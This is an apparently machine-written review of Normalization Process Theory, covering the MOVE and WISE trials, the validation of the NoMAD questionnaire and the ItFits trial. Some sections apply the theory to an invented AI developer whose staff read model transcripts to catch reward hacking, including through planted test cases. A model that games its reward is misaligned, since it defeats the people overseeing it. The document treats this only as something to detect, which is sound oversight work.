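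May, Finch and Rapley also stress that nobody audited WISE. In the process evaluation, Kennedy and colleagues describe self-management support as hidden work that doctors delegated to nurses. But nobody audited the MOVE nurses' notes either, and their checklist stayed in use. The more important difference may be that Victoria required nurses to screen for violence and to record each screening, safety plan or referral. Their managers made little use of these records, but the work was official and documented.

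### Rational avoidance

A nurse who gave a patient the PRISMS form might learn that he was lonely, could not afford to eat well and had stopped taking his tablets. She would then have a few minutes to deal with these problems as well as complete the tasks that earned money. If she did not use the form, the problems would not come up, and she could finish the appointment on time. May, Finch and Rapley see this kind of rational avoidance in WISE.

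They distinguish avoiding a practice for lack of time from resistance and inertia. Someone who lacks the time may understand the practice and believe in it. Further training would make her more aware of what she was leaving undone but would not give her time to do it, so she needs more capacity or a smaller task.

The MOVE nurses faced a similar danger, since a woman who discloses violence may need far more help than a nurse can give in one visit. They may have asked anyway because they could respond with a safety plan, which a nurse and a mother can discuss during the visit. Referrals depended on overstretched services elsewhere and never reached 1 per cent. This explanation fits the results, though neither trial tested it.

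Avoidance is also difficult to distinguish from other reasons for doing nothing. Many WISE nurses thought they already worked in this way, and some did not see it as their job. Patients gave them little encouragement. None of the 24 patients interviewed had noticed any change after the training, and they did not usually see their general practice as the place to get this kind of help. A nurse who never considered using PRISMS was not weighing her workload. The researchers could have found out how many nurses were doing so by giving some of them longer appointments and seeing whether they started using the form.

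### How the guidebooks made WISE look adopted

Clinicians treated the WISE guidebooks differently from PRISMS. Of those who answered the survey, 88 per cent said they used the guidebooks, and 51 per cent said they used them regularly. A manager who saw only these figures might have concluded that WISE was becoming routine.

The patients' answers did not reflect this. Over the year, 25 per cent of patients in the training arm reported receiving a guidebook, compared with 24 per cent in the other arm. The proportions encouraged to use community programmes or patient groups were also nearly the same. The WISE guidebooks were available only through the trial, so patients in the comparison arm must have meant other booklets. Perhaps the trained staff gave out WISE guidebooks instead of other booklets they would have given out anyway, or perhaps the clinicians who answered the survey were the keenest.

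Nurses were used to giving patients information, and a guidebook required no change in the conversation. WISE was supposed to begin with the patient's own priorities and find support to match, but a nurse could hand over a booklet without asking about either. May, Finch and Rapley call this "pseudo-normalization", in which part of an intervention becomes routine because it fits what people already do, and its popularity hides the failure of the rest. They warn that the appearance of success may even prevent further efforts, because anyone who checks will find staff using the materials.

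WISE also illustrates the limits of plasticity. The researchers had limited the training to what staff would accept, and they let each general practice decide how to use the method. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge in the trial report that such flexibility can weaken an intervention's effects. WISE was therefore quite easy to adapt, but the setting hardly changed to accommodate it, and staff mostly kept the part that required the least of them.

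An evaluator can guard against this by choosing a measure that is hard to satisfy without changing the work. The number of guidebooks handed out is a poor measure, and counting the patients who discussed a priority of their own would have been better. In MOVE, completed checklists showed only that nurses were using the form, whereas safety plans showed that some conversations had led to something. Taft and colleagues still call for more research on whether safety planning benefits women.

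### How much the comparison can bear

NPT was part of both trials from the beginning, which is unusual. *Using Normalization Process Theory in feasibility studies and process evaluations* (May, Cummings and colleagues, 2018) found 108 studies of health care interventions that used NPT as their main framework, only 26 of them controlled. The theory's own developers compared MOVE and WISE much later, using six published papers, after the results were known. One of them, Carl May, had also joined a workshop in which the WISE researchers refined their analysis. An explanation fitted to known results can help diagnose what happened, but it is a weak test of the theory.

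The trials also differed in nearly every respect that might matter, including country, health system and type of patient. The Australian nurses had a single sensitive subject to raise, which the government already required them to raise, while the English staff were supposed to change how they dealt with three long-term conditions. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

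Success was also judged differently, mainly by what nurses did in MOVE and by how patients felt and coped in WISE. WISE might have looked like a partial success if the researchers had relied on what staff said about the guidebooks, and MOVE might have looked less successful if the researchers had measured whether women were safer a year later.

May, Finch and Rapley attribute the WISE result to poor implementation and describe the evidence for its components as sound. In the trial report, Kennedy and colleagues are less confident about that evidence. They say their results agree with growing evidence that self-management support of all kinds brings patients limited benefit, and that some of this evidence appeared during the trial. Staff did too little of the work for the trial to show whether WISE would have failed even if they had carried it out in full.

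MOVE is also difficult to interpret. NPT's third proposition is that a practice lasts only while people keep investing in it. May, Finch and Rapley cite the rise in safety planning as rare evidence for this proposition, but they also suggest that the work can become "self-sustaining" once it is embedded. If self-sustaining work no longer needs investment, MOVE would count against the proposition. They could reply that the nurses were still investing, since they kept using the checklist after the researchers had left. That is plausible, but supporting it would require measuring the nurses' effort separately from the survival of the practice, because otherwise any practice that lasts will seem to confirm the theory.

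### When a transcript reader finds something

If these findings apply to the invented developer, reading transcripts may not be the main burden. Suppose a reader finds ten suspicious transcripts in her sample of 200, and each takes three hours to investigate. Reading the sample took 17 hours, and investigating the ten will take another 30. If nobody has set aside those 30 hours, she has good reason to give the model the benefit of the doubt, and she may do so without being careless or opposed to the review.

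The company could reduce this temptation by deciding in advance who investigates and what the reader can do on her own. For instance, she might send a faulty scoring program straight back to the person who wrote it, much as the MOVE nurses could make a safety plan without waiting for another service. The company should also look at what it rewards, because if engineers' bonuses depend on finishing runs by a certain date, the review will have to compete with the bonuses as WISE did with the pay scheme.

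Pseudo-normalization is a risk here as well. The company might add a "transcripts reviewed" box to the form that accompanies each checkpoint, and soon every form would have it ticked. Engineers are used to filling in forms, so ticking the box would become routine more easily than reading the transcripts. A better sign would be whether anyone investigates when a reader reports a problem. The planted cases that test whether readers recognize reward hacking could test this too, if the person who plants them waits to see whether anyone investigates before the checkpoint moves on.

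## Measuring how far a practice has become routine

A ticked box on a checkpoint's form is weak evidence that anyone has read the transcripts. A manager who wants to know more could ask the staff using NoMAD (Normalization MeAsure Development), a questionnaire that Tracy Finch, Carl May and others developed for people who carry out a new practice. It turns NPT's four mechanisms into statements that staff can agree or disagree with.

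### What staff rate

NoMAD starts with a few questions about the respondent's job. Staff then answer three general items, rating from 0 to 10 how familiar the practice feels, how far it is a normal part of their work now, and how far they expect it to become one.

The main part of the questionnaire has twenty items on the four mechanisms. Staff choose from five answers, running from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", or mark an item as not relevant to their role, to the current stage or to the practice itself. The table gives the items in shortened wording, with "it" where the questionnaire has the name of the practice.

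| Mechanism | Component | Item |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Differentiation | I see how it differs from the usual way of working |
| | Communal specification | Staff here share an understanding of its purpose |
| | Individual specification | I understand how it affects the nature of my work |
| | Internalization | I see its potential value for my work |
| Cognitive participation | Initiation | Key people drive it forward and involve others |
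| | Legitimation | Taking part is a legitimate part of my role |
| | Enrolment | I'm open to new ways of working with colleagues to use it |
| | Activation | I will go on supporting it |
| Collective action | Interactional workability | I can easily fit it into my existing work |
| | Relational integration | It disrupts working relationships |
| | Relational integration | I trust other people's ability to use it |
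| | Skill-set workability | The work goes to people with suitable skills |
| | Skill-set workability | Staff get enough training |
| | Contextual integration | There are enough resources for it |
| | Contextual integration | Management supports it adequately |
| Reflexive monitoring | Systematization | I know of reports about its effects |
| | Communal appraisal | Staff agree that it is worthwhile |
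| | Individual appraisal | I value its effects on my work |
| | Reconfiguration | Feedback can help to improve it |
| | Reconfiguration | I can change how I work with it |

Agreement is a good sign for every item except the one about disrupted relationships, so anyone calculating an average has to reverse the answers to that item first.

The general items are direct questions about whether the practice has become normal. The other twenty cover the work that, according to NPT, makes it normal, so a team can score well on them in its first month, before the practice has become routine.

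### How the developers chose the items

In writing the questionnaire, Rapley, Girling and colleagues produced three to seven items for each of NPT's sixteen components, 112 in all, and cut these to 47 by ranking and discussing them (*Improving the normalization of complex interventions*, part 1, 2018).

They then held 30 interviews with professionals who designed, evaluated or delivered complex interventions. Interviewees read each item aloud, chose an answer and explained their reasoning. The team avoided interviewing people who had worked with NPT, because the items had to make sense to staff who had never heard of it.

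The word "we" caused confusion in the first 18 interviews. A researcher running a trial did not know whether it meant her own team or the people delivering the treatment. Some interviewees answered as both a researcher and a clinician. Others could not say whether taking part in the intervention was just part of their job, because they were only evaluating it.

Rapley and colleagues replaced "we" with a reference to the organization's staff and introduced the "not relevant" answers. After nine more interviews, they decided to limit NoMAD to people who directly deliver or receive an intervention. The last three interviews were with people from the first round, who now had no difficulty. Under this rule, the transcript readers at the invented developer would fill in the questionnaire, but the head of research would not.

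The survey had 53 items by this stage, partly because the team had split some that covered two things at once. Twenty-three people who knew NPT well judged how closely each item matched its component, and the team used their answers to reduce the list to 43. Five clinical staff then piloted the survey. One said it might be very good at raising the alarm "without ever discovering what the actual problem is".

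In the second part of the same work, Finch, Girling and colleagues (2018) tested the 43 items in six projects, including a digital health record, a service to help people stop smoking and a sports programme. They received 831 questionnaires, but only 522 people had answered any of the 43 items, and 413 had answered them all. At the five sites where they knew how many people were invited, the response rate was 35 per cent. They used these answers to choose the final 20 items, keeping at least one for each component.

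### Whether the items belong together

Researchers usually check a questionnaire of this kind with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a group of items. If staff who see the value of a practice also tend to understand its purpose, the alpha for coherence will be high. Alpha normally lies between 0 and 1, and researchers commonly regard 0.7 as adequate.

Alpha depends on the number of items, *k*, and on the average correlation between them, *r*. A correlation of 0 means that two sets of answers have no linear relationship, and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. In its standardized form,

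alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A high alpha for the whole questionnaire partly results from its length. Four items with an average correlation of 0.38 have an alpha of 0.71, while twenty items with an average correlation of only 0.29 have an alpha of 0.89.

Researchers have since tested NoMAD in several other languages. Freund, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of the German Normalisation Process Theory Measure G-NoMAD*, combined answers from four projects, most of them from doctors who owned their practices. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Validity and reliability of the Chinese version of the Normalization MeAsure Development(NoMAD)*, surveyed nurses at one hospital who used a phone-based system to assess patients' risk of pressure injuries. Åberg, Wallin and colleagues (2025), in *A multicentre validation study of the Swedish version*, pooled answers from the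 early stages of six projects in health and social care. They had 448 respondents but could analyse only the 333 who had rated every item.

| Version | Respondents | Coherence | Cognitive participation | Collective action | Reflexive monitoring | All 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | up to 522 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| German | 539 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
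| Chinese | 258 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Swedish | 333 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

These alphas are all adequate or better, except those for reflexive monitoring in English and collective action in Swedish. But a high alpha doesn't necessarily mean that people answered thoughtfully, since a person who ticks "agree" for every item also raises it.

### Telling the four mechanisms apart

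Reporting four separate scores is useful only if they contain different information. Researchers test this with confirmatory factor analysis. They specify in advance which items should reflect the same underlying factor. For NoMAD, they specify four factors, one per mechanism. They then check how closely the correlations in people's answers match those this arrangement predicts. The analysis also gives each item a loading, which is the strength of its relationship to its factor.

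Finch and colleagues found a reasonable fit at first, then improved it by combining the items into nine bundles and making two adjustments that the data suggested. They also tested the arrangement on the same answers they had used to choose the items, which makes a good fit more likely. The translated versions are a better test because they began with a fixed list of items. In the German study, four factors fitted only slightly better than one. The difference was clearer in the Swedish study, where a statistical test rejected the single factor.

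People who score high on one NoMAD mechanism tend to score high on the others. Correlations between mechanisms ranged from 0.49 to 0.68 in the English version and from 0.64 to 0.76 in the German. In the Swedish version they reached 0.94, between coherence and reflexive monitoring. Åberg and colleagues consider this the main drawback of their results. They had not seen such high correlations in other NoMAD studies and wondered whether the translation or an unlucky sample had caused them.

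However, the Swedish researchers calculated their correlations between estimates of the underlying factors, while Finch and colleagues used the raw scores. Random error in people's answers lowers correlations between raw scores. A standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two alphas. For coherence and cognitive participation in the English study, this gives 0.68 / √(0.71 × 0.81), or about 0.90. The same calculation for the German study gives 0.89. The overlap was therefore probably there from the start, not peculiar to the Swedish version.

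Two factors with a correlation of 0.94 share about 88 per cent of their variance. A team with a low score for coherence very probably has a low score for reflexive monitoring too, and a manager can learn almost nothing from a small gap between the two scores.

NPT predicts some overlap between scores for the four kinds of work, because each kind affects the others. But people who like a practice may also agree with every favourable statement about it. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, since either would produce high correlations. Following the same staff over time would help, especially if someone else independently recorded what they did.

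### Items that people misread

The item about disrupted relationships has caused trouble in several languages. In the Swedish study its loading was −0.27, which is negative, as expected for an unfavourable statement, but also weak. Åberg and colleagues note that a Dutch study had trouble with it too. In the Chinese study, 88 of the 258 nurses agreed that the new system disrupted working relationships, although 193 said they would continue to support it. Some of the 88 may have meant it, while others may not have noticed that the item was worded negatively. Many nurses also asked which relationships the item referred to.

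The Chinese nurses also had difficulty with the item on the nature of their work, because the Chinese word for "nature" is very abstract. Another item asked whether the work went to people with suitable skills. According to Jiang and colleagues, this question did not arise at the hospital, because every nurse was supposed to be able to use the system. Yet only two of the 258 nurses marked the item as not relevant and the rest rated it, which suggests that people will rate statements that hardly apply to them.

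The German projects had left out the "not relevant" answers and told people to choose the middle of the scale instead. A middle answer could therefore come from a doctor who was undecided or from one who worked alone and had no colleagues to judge. Freund and colleagues recommend restoring a "not applicable" answer. They also found that the item about knowing of reports had a loading of only 0.12, so it was almost unrelated to the other reflexive monitoring items.

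### What the scores mean

Finch and colleagues do not set a score that a practice must reach. They allow users to average the items for each mechanism and compare the averages between groups or sites, but warn that the meaning of the scores depends on the setting. For example, a practice that differs sharply from usual work may be easier to recognize but harder to take up. The item on whether a practice differs from usual work is also hard to interpret once the practice is fully routine, because staff could reasonably disagree that it differs from what is now their usual way of working.

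Scores on the twenty items are only moderately related to whether staff consider the practice normal. In the English study, the overall score had a correlation of 0.48 with a general item on how normal the practice was now and 0.58 with one on how normal people expected it to become. These correlations are probably too high, because the same people answered both sets of items in one sitting and the researchers had chosen the twenty items partly for their correlation with the general ones.

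In 2018 Rapley and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew whether NoMAD could predict the outcome of an implementation attempt. At the end of 2025, Åberg and colleagues were still calling for studies of whether people give the same answers when asked twice, whether scores respond to real change, and what a score of a given size means. *Systematic review of applications and properties of the NoMAD instrument* (Finch, Bührmann and colleagues, 2024) sets out a plan to bring together the existing evidence.

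NoMAD can still help teams start a conversation, even if they don't know exactly what a score means. Lamarche, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *The implementation and validation of the NoMAD*, invited health care teams at seven sites in Ontario to complete it six times in a year and gave each site its results as a traffic-light summary. A team can use such a summary to discuss why one light is red.

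### Tools for planning, explaining and repairing

A team that is still planning a practice has little to rate, so the online toolkit that preceded NoMAD is more suitable than NoMAD itself. Its sixteen statements, one for each component of the theory, help planners think about where problems are likely. The person who wrote the transcript-review rule, for example, might reach the statement about whether people accept the work as part of their job and realize that she never asked the engineers. The toolkit's developers did not validate it as a measure, so it is not suitable for comparing teams.

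Interviews are better for finding out why people do or do not carry out a practice. Researchers can code them with the 2022 coding manual, which also works for documents and observation notes. Its twelve main codes are the constructs for context, mechanisms and outcomes, and the sixteen components are optional extra codes for material that is detailed enough. When May and colleagues tested a longer draft of the manual on 77 interviews, they found it too complicated and felt that it "micro-managed" interpretation.

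Suppose an engineer tells an interviewer that he reads transcripts on Sunday evenings because he has no time during the week. On NoMAD, he might simply disagree that the review is easy to fit into his work. A researcher with the manual could code his remark under negotiated capacity and would also learn how he copes. But May and colleagues stress that coding does not replace interpretation or verify NPT, and that researchers should create new codes for anything the theory does not cover.

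The ItFits toolkit is an online guide for teams deciding what to do about such problems. In its four modules, a team sets goals and identifies barriers, chooses strategies to match them, draws up a work plan, and then applies the strategies and reviews the results. The ImpleMentAll project tested the toolkit on the introduction of online therapy at twelve sites in nine countries.

In 2025, May and colleagues published a list of strategies that could also help with choosing a remedy. They searched for studies that had used NPT, found 9,147 references and kept 63 papers. From these they derived 24 general strategies, one for each of the theory's four context constructs, sixteen components and four outcomes. Each strategy has four "micro-strategies" (96 in all), which cover what staff need to know, how to equip them to take part, how patients or other service users can contribute, and what leaders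 should do.

When a practice is hard to fit into the working day, May and colleagues suggest identifying how it affects people's routines, encouraging staff to share problems and solutions, and adjusting workflows. They also recommend finding out how it affects the daily lives of service users. This advice is sensible, but some other entries merely restate the goal, such as one leadership strategy to "ensure commitment of staff".

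The evidence is also thinnest for the strategies that matter most for routine use. May and colleagues cite studies beside most of the micro-strategies, but none beside the four for sustaining a practice or the four for updating an organization's norms and rules. The 63 papers were not designed to describe strategies, so the researchers had to infer them. Every paper had used NPT, although having three team members from other theoretical traditions may have limited the resulting bias. The researchers did not test whether people who follow the list do better than people who do not.

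### Scoring the transcript review in two teams

None of the validation studies described here involved an AI developer, so using NoMAD at one assumes that it is valid there too. Suppose the invented company adapts eight items and gives them to two teams of ten people. A score of 5 means "strongly agree" and 1 means "strongly disagree". The German studies numbered the answers the other way round, so anyone reporting results has to state the direction. The table shows each team's average answers.

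| Mechanism | Adapted item | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Staff here agree on what the transcript review is for | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| | I see how the review could help my work | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Cognitive participation | Reading transcripts is a proper part of my job | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| | I will go on supporting the review | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Collective action | I can easily fit the review into my work | 3.8 | 2.1 |
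| | The review disrupts working relationships | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Reflexive monitoring | I know of reports on what the reviews have achieved | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| | I can change how I carry out the review | 3.8 | 3.0 |

To reverse the item about working relationships, the company subtracts each answer from 6. Team A's average becomes 4.0 and Team B's becomes 2.5. The company can then average the two items for each mechanism:

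| Mechanism | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Cognitive participation | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Collective action | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Reflexive monitoring | 3.6 | 2.8 |

If the company forgot to reverse-score the item, the scores for collective action would be 2.9 and 2.8, and the largest difference between the teams would almost disappear.

The scores suggest that Team B understands and supports the review but has trouble carrying it out. The team may also have little chance to learn from the reviews or improve them. Another presentation about reward hacking would probably be a waste of time, and the company should first look at the team's workload.

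The difference of 0.1 in coherence means very little. In a team of ten, one person could produce it by changing one answer by two points. The short version is also less reliable than the full one. If two coherence items have the same average correlation as the four in the English study, their alpha is only about 0.55.

The company should count "not relevant" answers separately, because it leaves them out of the average. If four people in Team B said that reading transcripts was not relevant to their role, the average for the other six might still be high, even though those four answers may be the most important result in the survey. People in such a small team may also doubt that their answers are anonymous, and give their manager the answers they think she wants.

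The company still needs to check what the teams did. Suppose each team finished twelve runs during the period, and every checkpoint's form has a tick in the "transcripts reviewed" box. The logs show that Team B's readers opened an average of 190 of the 200 transcripts in each sample, while Team A's opened 40. At five minutes per transcript, that is nearly 16 hours of reading per run for Team B and just over three for Team A.

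Team A may find the review easy because it does so little of it. Team B does almost all of the review, but the strain may be too much to sustain for long. A manager who had only the questionnaire would have worried only about Team B, when Team A may need as much attention or more.

The logs also have limits, since a reader can open a transcript without reading it carefully, and people who know their opened files are being counted may open more of them. Planting known cases of reward hacking in the transcripts would show whether readers notice them. Somebody will have to ask Team A's readers why they stop at 40.

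## Evidence that the theory explains, predicts or improves implementation

Researchers can use NPT to explain why a practice became routine, to predict whether one will, or to help one become routine. Each use needs its own evidence, because a convincing explanation of a failed project does not show that anyone could have predicted the failure, and someone who predicts a failure may still be unable to prevent it.

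In 2009 the theory's developers described their own early applications as "road testing", which they distinguished from formal testing. Researchers have since used NPT in more than a hundred studies, mostly to explain what happened.

### Explaining what happened

Four reviews describe how health researchers have used the theory. The earliest, *A qualitative systematic review of studies using the normalization process theory* (McEvoy, Ballini and colleagues, 2014), covered articles published from 2006 to June 2012. The largest is the 2018 review by May and colleagues. The other two are narrower. *Application of normalisation process theory in understanding implementation processes* (Huddlestone, Turner and colleagues, 2020) covered the theory's use in British primary care, and *Supporting translation of research evidence into practice* (Williams, Lennox and colleagues, 2023) covered its use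 in and around randomized trials.

| Review | Coverage | Use of NPT in advance | Criticism of NPT | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McEvoy and colleagues | 29 articles | 1 article | Several articles, not counted | Four of the six had helped to develop NPT |
| May and colleagues | 108 studies in 130 papers | 54 studies had it in their protocol | About 10% of papers | Included NPT's main developers |
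| Huddlestone and colleagues | 29 studies in 31 articles | 8 articles | 9 of the 25 articles that commented on using it | None of the main developers |
| Williams and colleagues | 42 studies in 48 articles | 34 studies, before or during the trial | 11 studies | None of the main developers |

The reviews are good evidence that researchers find NPT useful. McEvoy and colleagues found 20 papers that discussed the experience of using it, and in 15 of these, researchers said it helped them identify what promoted or hindered a practice. In the 2018 review, May and colleagues judged that the four mechanisms could explain the outcome in all but one of the 108 studies.

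This is weaker support than it may appear. May and colleagues included a study only if NPT was its main framework, so they would have missed any researcher who tried the theory, found it unhelpful and switched to another. McEvoy and colleagues complain that authors seldom explained why they had chosen NPT over other theories, as do Huddlestone and colleagues. Another theory might have explained the same cases equally well.

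The reviews also draw on much of the same research. Eighteen of the 31 articles in the primary care review were already in the 2018 review, and work from the WISE trial or its preparation appears in all four reviews.

NPT's developers helped to write some of the reviews, which is a reason for caution, though May and colleagues took some steps to limit bias. Two people who had not helped to develop the theory screened the abstracts, and nobody extracted data from their own papers. The two reviews without the main developers were also favourable. But all the reviewers depended on what authors chose to write about a theory they had already decided to use, and nearly three-quarters of the trial studies reported no difficulty with it.

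Researchers have begun to use NPT earlier in their projects. The figure of 34 out of 42 trial studies overstates this change, because Williams and colleagues counted any use that began before or during the trial. Only five studies used NPT from the start of the design, and at least seven of the 34 first used it when analysing their data. The reviewers found protocols for 39 of the studies, and only 12 mentioned NPT. A researcher may also plan to use NPT, for example by asking staff about coherence, without predicting which clinics will struggle.

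Few researchers have followed a practice long enough to see it become routine. May and colleagues found that studies often concentrated on the early stages, and Huddlestone and colleagues found none that covered the whole course of an intervention. One exception in the 2018 review was a study of revalidation, the process by which British doctors show that they remain fit to practise. The researchers interviewed senior decision-makers in 2011, 2013 and 2015.

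### Predicting what will happen

To test whether NPT can predict implementation, researchers would have to assess a practice early, record what they expected, and later check whether people were still using it. NoMAD could supply the early assessment, but its predictive value is unproven. The English, German, Chinese and Swedish validation studies did not compare its scores with observations of what staff later did. The four reviews do not fill this gap, because they record how researchers used NPT rather than how often their predictions came true.

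The ItFits trial used NoMAD scores as its main measure, but the researchers who planned it had no earlier data on how these scores change over time, so they had to assume that the toolkit being tested would raise them by 5 per cent. The trial could have helped to test whether staff scores predict patient numbers, since it recorded both every three months. But the published analysis treats the two separately, and any link would have been hard to estimate with only twelve organizations.

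Predicting implementation would also require knowing how much each kind of work matters, which May left open in 2006. In 2018, May and colleagues still only hypothesized that some mechanisms matter more than others. They hoped NoMAD would lead to statistical models of how the mechanisms work.

One American study in their review suggests what such a model might include. It examined care managers in primary care, who help patients with chronic illnesses. Trust between the managers and other staff seemed to develop only where the work was feasible, assigned to suitable people and supported by the organization. In NPT's terms, relational integration appeared to result from the other three components of collective action. If that holds elsewhere, team-building is unlikely to establish a practice that staff don't have time for.

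Some predictions may also be made too early to be useful. McEvoy and colleagues hoped that planners would use NPT to change or stop projects that were unlikely to succeed. A European project later used the theory to choose guidelines and training for consultations between doctors and migrants. Huddlestone and colleagues report that the project's researchers had trouble answering some of the theory's sixteen questions because they did not yet know which people or sites would be involved.

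### The ItFits trial

*Effectiveness of Self-guided Tailored Implementation Strategies* (Vis, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2023) reports the randomized trial of the ItFits planning toolkit. The trial's twelve mental health organizations were introducing online cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured psychological treatment that patients follow on a website or app, usually with some help from a therapist. Thirty-nine local staff used the toolkit to plan the introduction. Another 456 people, mostly therapists and those who referred patients to them, answered NoMAD every three months during the 30-month trial.

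The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which every organization eventually receives the toolkit and start dates are assigned at random. For the first six months, all twelve organizations continued their usual methods, such as training and publicity. Two then began using the toolkit, followed by another two every three months, until the last pair started in month 21 (Bührmann, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2020, *Tailored implementation of internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy*).

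This design lets researchers compare each organization with itself before and after it receives the toolkit. Organizations still waiting for the toolkit show how scores are changing without it. However, measurements with the toolkit come later, on average, than those without it, so researchers have to separate its effect from everything else that changes over time. This trial ran through earthquakes, bush fires and the COVID-19 pandemic.

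Vis and colleagues estimated that the toolkit raised normalization by 0.09 points on a five-point scale (P = .02). Their figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.17. The effect was 0.12 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions. It is equivalent to each person moving up one step on about two of NoMAD's twenty items. Organizations' average scores ranged from 3.11 to 4.32, a gap more than thirteen times the effect.

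The simple averages were even closer, at 3.63 under usual implementation and 3.67 with the toolkit. The estimated effect is larger because scores under usual implementation fell by about 0.13 points over time. The toolkit offset part of this decline.

The article describes 1 as "completely agree" and 5 as "completely disagree", so a higher score would mean less normalization on most of NoMAD's items, yet Vis and colleagues treat higher scores as more normalized throughout. They may have reversed the answers before analysing them, or the description may be a mistake. If neither is true, the toolkit slightly reduced normalization.

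Vis and colleagues had expected therapists to face the greatest change, because they deliver the treatment, but the estimated effect on therapists' scores was −0.02 (P = .81), compared with 0.10 (P = .06) for everyone else. The test statistics printed for these two groups do not match their P values, so the exact P values are doubtful. The therapists' result is also imprecise. If the 0.07 printed beside it is a standard error, as it appears to be, the true effect could be anywhere between about −0.16 and 0.12, a range that includes the average effect for all staff.

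Patients' use of the treatment did not change significantly. Under usual implementation, 18 per cent of the 3,256 patients referred received an adequate amount of treatment, compared with 21 per cent of 3,935 with the toolkit. Vis and colleagues' conclusion that the toolkit had no effect on uptake is slightly too strong. Their estimate for completed treatment was positive, with a P value of .07, so a real increase is possible, although the trial does not provide good evidence of one.

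Local teams found the toolkit usable, gave it 7.1 out of 10 for helpfulness and did not spend significantly more time on implementation. Vis and colleagues think managers may want to use it despite the small effect. They also cite a Cochrane review which found that adapting implementation to local barriers raised the odds of health professionals following guidelines by 56 per cent. Most approaches tested before ItFits relied on outside experts, whereas local staff can use the toolkit by themselves.

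Even a large effect would have been ambiguous evidence for NPT. The toolkit combines ideas from the theory with lists of barriers and strategies from other research, and with advice on consulting colleagues and writing a work plan. The trial compared the toolkit with whatever the organizations already did, so a different planning tool might have worked equally well. NPT's developers also helped to run the trial. Vis and colleagues propose further trials to find out which parts of the toolkit matter.

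### Categories that overlap

Researchers who use NPT often find it hard to decide which category their material belongs to. McEvoy and colleagues had this difficulty when they reviewed an Australian study of depression care, in which practice nurses and receptionists doubted that they had a role. The reviewers thought this doubt could come under legitimation, which is part of cognitive participation, or skill-set workability, which is part of collective action.

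They reply that sorting interview material is always difficult and that NPT's categories work together instead of competing. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that comments about planning a practice usually belong under coherence or cognitive participation, and comments about doing it under collective action or reflexive monitoring.

This reply is reasonable if the aim is to notice problems, because a researcher will notice the receptionists' doubts whichever heading she puts them under. It is less satisfactory if she wants to compare hospitals or decide which mechanism failed. The four mechanisms are not meant to be stages, but the rule of thumb makes them look that way because anyone who follows it will tend to find coherence early and collective action late. Strong correlations between NoMAD's scales suggest that a questionnaire does not easily separate the mechanisms either.

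The vocabulary makes this harder. Williams and colleagues report that the MOVE researchers had to put considerable effort into understanding the categories before they could apply them. May and colleagues acknowledged the problem in 2018 and expected new training packages to help. Five years later, 22 of the 42 studies in the trial review did not specify any of the sixteen components. The four mechanisms may have been enough for those studies, but the papers did not explain the omission.

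### Agency, beliefs and the people on the receiving end

Some critics think NPT gives too much weight to what people do and too little to the conditions they work in. The researchers who evaluated a training programme for the carers of stroke patients said the theory placed "undue emphasis on individual and collective agency". May and colleagues reply that later versions of the theory deal with context. They also report that most researchers were still using the 2009 version, so the criticism still applies to much of the research.

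Other researchers, studying arm rehabilitation after a stroke, argued that NPT neglects beliefs and should not be used alone, because people's beliefs also affect whether a practice becomes routine. NPT's supporters answer that it is a theory of work and leaves attitudes to psychology. This division is not entirely clear, because NoMAD asks staff what they think, including whether they see the potential value of a practice and whether they value its effects.

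Another weak point is the limited attention to patients' experience. Of the 29 articles that McEvoy and colleagues reviewed, twelve drew only on health professionals and one only on patients. The WISE researchers said that NPT gave too little attention to people who receive an intervention, particularly when it is supposed to make them partners in their care. Patients also do some of the work when they have to fill in a form, learn a technique or change their diet.

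The developers say that nothing in NPT restricts it to professionals, and they have used it to study the burden that treatment places on patients. Huddlestone and colleagues suggest that researchers may leave patients out because planners do. These points are a good answer to the claim that NPT cannot deal with patients, but the developers extended the theory to cover this burden, which suggests that the original categories were not quite enough.

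### What the theory leaves out

NPT's developers leave some subjects, such as individual behaviour change, to other theories. Researchers have also found material that does not fit NPT's categories. In a study of people with heart failure, this was mainly the emotional work of living with the illness. In a study of patients in a melanoma trial, it was the psychological burden of taking part.

McEvoy and colleagues see such gaps as a healthy sign that researchers are thinking critically. They also mention a review of e-health research in which only 6 per cent of the issues fell outside NPT's categories. The low figure could mean that the theory covers the important issues, or that its categories are broad enough to include almost any issue.

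A researcher who looks for four kinds of work may ask questions that produce evidence of them. Researchers on an osteoarthritis study included in two of the reviews worried that NPT would influence what they collected and how they interpreted it, so they deliberately explored themes outside the theory. Other researchers can do the same, but this does not solve the problem of explanations that would fit any result.

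In the ItFits trial, for example, scores fell, although Vis and colleagues had expected them to rise as staff worked to introduce the treatment. They suggest that staff may have discovered how complicated the treatment was, become discouraged when patients dropped out, or lost enthusiasm for a long research project. Each explanation is plausible and fits NPT, in which a poor opinion of a practice can weaken the other kinds of work. Rising scores would have fitted the theory too. Vis and colleagues call the decline surprising and say it needs further debate as the theory develops. The decline could also be due to a flaw in NoMAD, since nobody had established how well it detects change.

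### What would count against it

As the MOVE trial showed, the claim that a practice lasts only while people invest in it is hard to refute if carrying out the practice counts as investment. Researchers could test a narrower claim by looking at the other three kinds of work, which are explaining the practice, recruiting colleagues to it and reviewing its results. If practices regularly stayed in use for years after all three had stopped, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

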